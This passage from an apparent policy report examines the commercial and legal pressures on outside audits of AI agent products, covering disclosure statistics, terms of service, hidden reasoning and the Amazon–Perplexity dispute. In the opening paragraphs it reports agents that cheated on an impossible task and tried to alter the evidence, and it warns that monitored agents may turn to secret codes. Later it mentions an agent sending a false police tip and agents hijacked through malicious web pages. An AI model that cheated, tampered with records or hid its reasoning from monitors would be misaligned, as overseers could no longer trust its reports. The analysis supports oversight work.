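According to one analysis of the July attack, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but the penalty and the timing failed. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which would lose them only the credit for the task. An agent that had an impossible task and earned nothing by stopping could therefore never end up worse off by cheating. Giving agents credit for stopping and reporting that a task can't be done would change that. OpenAI had also set the grader in advance, which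 gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

These results are theoretical, and real agents may not weigh gains and penalties so neatly. A penalty for an AI model is a low score in training, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that writing a penalty into the objective does not necessarily change what the agent prefers to do. Training against a monitor can also backfire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring agents' reasoning and messages may push them towards using secret codes.

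An outside auditor usually can't set these penalties. If the clinic's payment agent hid a wrong payment, the auditor could report it and the clinic could withhold the vendor's fees, but only someone who trains the model could use the finding to change how the agent behaves. The auditor can more easily help with the first two conditions, by holding the latest hash as a witness and by choosing which payments to inspect after the agent has made them.

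## Commercial pressures for and against outside checks of agent products

An auditor could do either of these things only if the vendor agreed to hand over the hashes and the payment records. Companies that sell agents have commercial reasons to refuse such requests and others to welcome them. So far most have told the public little about how they test their products.

### What sellers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of agent products. It covers 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates found through AI-assisted searches. To qualify, a product had to be on public sale or free to use, work for many purposes, need no software engineering skill and act with little supervision. It also had to attract heavy public interest or come from a large or prominent company. The final list has 12 chat assistants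 with tools (including Claude Code), 5 browser agents, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for sales, customer support and office work.

Experts filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. They didn't test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

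| What the seller has made public | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Compliance with at least one general standard, such as SOC 2 | 25 |
| A reward scheme or other channel for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Scores on tests of what the agent can do | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just the model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

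The three products with documented outside testing were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23 others. Those products may still have been tested, because a seller may show results to customers privately. HubSpot, which sells business software, had its agent platform tested by a security firm but published neither the method nor the results.

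The makers of frontier models disclosed the most. Safety information was missing from 44% of the relevant fields for chat assistants, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business platforms. Of the 13 most autonomous products, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent, according to the AI Agent Index website. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* criticises the many sellers that publish safety information about the underlying model but little or nothing about the agent they built on it. The survey left out specialised products, so it has no entry for products like the clinic's appointment agent.

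### Autonomy as a selling point

Sellers advertise how much an agent can finish alone, so a product that asks for approval less often looks better in a demonstration. At the end of 2025, people using Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, couldn't easily step in once its agent had started a task, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Both products browse the web for consumers, so the difference was a design choice. Staufer and colleagues also found four products, including HubSpot's and IBM's, that act on their own but have no documented way to stop them.

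Sellers can defend using fewer approval prompts. Anthropic, for example, has evidence that its monitor catches many more dangerous commands than people do. But a seller can also gain from removing prompts while its customers bear the losses from mistakes that nobody reviewed. Cognition, which sells coding agents, has a standard contract, the *Master Services Agreement* (2026), that makes customers responsible for deciding where human review is appropriate. It also disclaims Cognition's liability for the consequences if they fail to review the agent's work.

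Most outside checks don't conflict with an agent's autonomy. An examiner who attacks a copy of the agent, or reads a sample of its finished work, doesn't interrupt any user. A conflict arises when an examiner reports that the agent should ask for approval more often. Keeping the report confidential wouldn't protect the seller, because users would notice the new prompts.

### Terms of service and protection for researchers

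Some sellers' contracts forbid steps that independent testing requires. Cognition's contract bars customers from reverse-engineering the product or publishing benchmarks or other performance information about it. A customer could probably still hire a consultant to test the agent privately, since the contract lets consultants use it on the customer's behalf, but other buyers would not learn the results. Cognition gives no reason in the contract for the ban on publishing. A seller could instead publish replies to badly run tests, which are a fair concern.

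The terms of use for popular AI models, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, have also restricted testing, according to the Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The companies wrote these terms to deter malicious users, which is reasonable because a criminal trying to get past a model's safeguards may type the same things as a researcher. But the threat of account suspension also discourages good-faith research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. A more recent comparison, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), still found terms that leave security researchers, social scientists and psychologists unsure what they may do.

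The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. In January the security company HackerOne (2026) launched one for AI systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised, take no legal action over it and exempt researchers from some restrictive terms. They also agree to support researchers if someone else pursues them over the authorised work. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne modelled it on earlier protections for people who test ordinary software, including a Justice Department policy. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice.

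A company can adopt HackerOne's safe harbour only for systems it owns or controls. The clinic's vendor could therefore authorise attacks on its own software, but not on the developer's underlying model or the websites the agent visits. A researcher testing the whole product might need three or four separate safe-harbour promises.

Limits on access for good-faith testers are among the easier obstacles to remove, because a company can change its own terms and ask researchers to register. Bans on publishing results are harder to deal with, because a confidential arrangement would satisfy the seller but leave every other buyer as uninformed as before.

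### Hidden reasoning

A model's written reasoning can show why an agent did something, but developers often hide it from users. In September 2024, OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A rival with the full text could train its own model on it and gain some of the same ability far more cheaply.

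Sixteen of the 30 products in the survey show users some reasoning. Ten show it alongside a detailed record of the agent's actions, and six give only a summary. A summary can leave out the sentence in which the agent decided to cheat. Charnock and colleagues point out that the full reasoning also helps an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it.

Developers have good reason to worry that outside checks will expose their secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and design. Evaluators who assess several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

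Confidential access removes most of this conflict, and developers have already tried it. METR read raw reasoning from four companies' models for its spring report, and OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators read raw reasoning but limited how much they could quote. A developer can keep the text on its own servers, record who opens each file, and close the evaluators' accounts when the work ends.

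An auditor of the clinic's agent would have more trouble than METR did. The developer may never give the vendor the raw reasoning, so the auditor would need access from the developer too. The developer has little reason to grant it for one small customer of the vendor, but it could agree to standard terms for auditors of every product built on its models.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

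Websites keep records of what visitors do, and these can expose a false or incomplete agent log, as Hugging Face's records did in July. But the records are much less useful if the site can't tell agents from people. Only seven of the 30 products publish stable identifying details that websites can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that cryptographically signed its requests so websites could confirm where they came from.

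A company that sells an AI agent can lose access to websites that recognise the agent, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows. Amazon blocked Perplexity's Comet agent from its customers' accounts on 19 August 2025. Within 24 hours, according to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity released an update designed to evade the block (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent, which it said interfered with its efforts to manage security risks. Amazon sued in November, alleging computer fraud.

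Perplexity argues that people should be able to choose a shopping assistant, and says that shoppers' login details stay on their own computers. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Perplexity also said Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads". Both companies have money at stake. An agent that goes straight to a product may ignore the adverts around it, and Amazon is developing its own shopping assistants.

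In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for the time being, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out:

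1. The customer asks the agent to find or buy something.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The customer's browser carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly in this process. The judges therefore concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian anti-hacking law. On 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

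The ruling concerns only a temporary order and those two laws, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The result could differ for a more autonomous agent or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service or committed some other civil wrong. The judges said they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", as quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

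Amazon has since changed its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords.

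The August ruling has a drawback for outside checks because it favours agents that work through the customer's own computer, where websites find them harder to recognise. ChatGPT Agent identifies itself the most reliably, but because it runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts, it may have weaker legal protection than an agent that resembles a human shopper. No court has yet decided such a case.

The judges also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. An independent test of Comet could have helped settle how serious those concerns were, but Staufer and colleagues had found no published test.

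Researchers also had a stake in the case, because they use automated tools to study websites. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed with the American Civil Liberties Union. The brief warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research. The ruling offers researchers only limited reassurance, because if the user is the one who accesses a site, the site could sue a researcher who runs an automated tool.

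A confidential arrangement between the seller and an auditor can't remove this conflict, because the website itself needs to recognise the agent. Sellers will have little reason to identify their agents while websites can respond by blocking them. Websites and sellers could agree terms of access, or a law could limit when a site may refuse an agent that identifies itself.

### Customers' secrets and deleted records

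An auditor learns most from an agent's real work, but the records of that work often contain customers' confidential information. Cognition promises to show this information only to staff and contractors who need it to carry out the contract and who are bound to keep it confidential. An auditor checking the agent for the public might not qualify. When the contract ends, each side must return or destroy the other's confidential information. Customers have good reason to want these promises, and a bank would be unlikely to give an agent its code without them.

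Vendors can allow an audit while keeping the records confidential. Customers can consent to the audit in their contracts, and the auditor can read the records on the vendor's premises, with names removed where possible.

Deleting records is a harder problem. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. If it had deleted its records after 30 days, it probably couldn't have traced the tip. An auditor can take a sample before the deletion date, but nobody knows in advance which records an investigation will need.

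The clinic's vendor could delete the text of patients' messages early and keep only a list of which tool the agent used, when, and on whose record. The list would show that the agent opened a patient's file, but perhaps not whether it had a good reason. Protecting privacy this way therefore means losing some evidence, and the people affected may reasonably prefer that trade-off.

### Releases faster than assessments

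Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks to examine a model. The longest assessments they describe take more than 20 working days. Developers have reason to resist assessments this long, because their own staff must support the evaluators and a release can be delayed while rivals take customers.

Suppose a developer replaces its model every six weeks and an assessment takes four. If the assessment starts on the day of release, its results apply to the current model for only two weeks. If the developer holds each release until the results are ready, customers get the model four weeks late. Starting the assessment four weeks before release avoids the delay, but the evaluators then need confidential access to a model that may still change.

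Earlier access would therefore remove much of this conflict. Standard terms would also help, because the two sides wouldn't have to negotiate each assessment from scratch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate the work. They also suggest matching the depth of access to the size of the change, with basic access for a minor update and the deepest access for a large jump in ability. But someone still has to decide which updates are minor, and a developer in a hurry has a motive to classify most updates as minor.

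If evaluators find a serious fault just before the release date, the developer has to choose between releasing the model with the fault and delaying it, letting rivals get ahead.

Vendors can save time by sharing assessments. Nearly all of the 30 products ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. One thorough examination of a model could serve every vendor that uses it, and each vendor would then need to test only its own tools, instructions and permissions.

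### Findings that could reach a court

A written finding can hurt a seller in a lawsuit. If an auditor reports that one planted attack in ten succeeds and the seller releases the agent anyway, someone the agent later harms can use the report to show that the seller knew about the weakness. A promise of confidentiality protects the seller only partly. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on its data breach to customers suing over the breach. Cognition's contract allows either side to disclose confidential information when a court requires it.

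Sellers of generative AI tools already limit the legal claims their customers can bring. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found that 51% of 86 tools required arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, and 47% barred users from suing as a group. An earlier study of online services generally found higher figures, 66% and 65%. But a substantial majority of the AI terms also ruled out negligence claims and capped damages, and most let the provider change the terms at any time.

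With such terms, a seller has less to fear from customers seeing an audit report than it might suggest. The terms don't bind third parties, such as the maintainer of the public software project that Claude attacked during AISI's test. Arbitration is also usually private, so the public loses one way to learn about an agent's faults.

Lawmakers could encourage audits by keeping the reports out of court, but people with a good claim would then lose evidence. Brundage and colleagues want the law to protect good-faith auditing while still leaving victims someone to hold liable. One compromise would protect the auditor's report but not the facts behind it, so a victim's lawyers could still demand the logs and test the agent themselves. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because that work would be slower and more expensive for the victim than using the report.

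### Records split between three companies

Several companies usually contribute to one agent, and each sees only part of what it does. HubSpot provides a platform, customers set up their own agents on it, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. If the clinic's agent sent a patient's results to the wrong address, the evidence might be divided like this:

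| Company | What it can probably see | What it probably can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model version and the full reasoning | The clinic's rules about who may receive results |
| Vendor | Its own instructions to the agent and the log of tool calls | The full reasoning, and how staff at the clinic used the agent |
| Clinic | Patient records, permissions and the patient's complaint | Which model version ran, and why it chose that address |

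Contracts shift responsibility down this chain. The consumer terms of OpenAI, Google and xAI place much of the risk of relying on an answer with the user, according to Loyal Agents, a website about the duties agents owe their users. A vendor that builds on those models can promise its customers more, but it then takes on risks it can't fully control. The Ninth Circuit's decision also treats the user as the one who acts, at least under anti-hacking law. The user can therefore end up with the most responsibility despite having the least technical information.

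Developers and vendors can give a good reason for the division, since neither wants the other to read its trade secrets or its customers' data. A confidential arrangement suits this problem best. An examiner bound to secrecy could receive all three sets of records and reconstruct what happened without showing any company the others' files. The companies would have to agree to this in their contracts before any incident, because afterward each may hope that the missing records would have shown somebody else to be at fault.

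### Pressures in favour of checks

Large customers can make sellers produce evidence by refusing to buy without it. In the survey, 25 of the 30 products met at least one general standard, such as SOC 2, but only five came with the seller's own safety results. This is most likely because purchasing departments have asked for SOC 2 reports for years and have only recently begun to ask how an agent behaves under attack. If so, sellers respond to what buyers request, and the wording of buyers' questionnaires may be a bigger obstacle than sellers' reluctance.

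A bank can also get the seller to drop a ban on publishing test results or grant a right to audit, because the seller wants the contract, while the clinic has to accept the standard terms. The clinic benefits from the bank's bargaining only if the seller gives every customer the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, especially for health and defence. Governments buy enough to change what sellers routinely provide, and they could insist that small customers see the results too.

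Fear of a public incident has less predictable effects. Eight of the 30 products had known security incidents or reported concerns. In 2025 security researchers found several ways to hijack Comet through malicious web pages and addresses. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no results showing how well Comet resists them. Eighteen products have a channel for reporting flaws, which suggests that most sellers want to hear about a fault before an attacker finds it, though they don't necessarily want anyone else to hear about it. Stanford HAI argues that fear of exposing flaws keeps most companies from helping outsiders test their systems.

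Sellers will therefore accept private testing more readily than published results. Private testing still helps buyers if it leads to repairs, but it doesn't let them choose the safer product.

Developers sometimes accept a delay to make their models safer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and OpenAI has paused some of its training for two weeks.

Anthropic's freeze lasted about as long as the four-week assessment in the example above, though it delayed changes to training rather than a release. Competition therefore leaves some room for delay, but both companies decided for themselves when to slow down, and rivals could use the time to catch up. Slower releases would have a practical benefit for vendors, because an outside test of an agent stays valid longer when the underlying model doesn't change.
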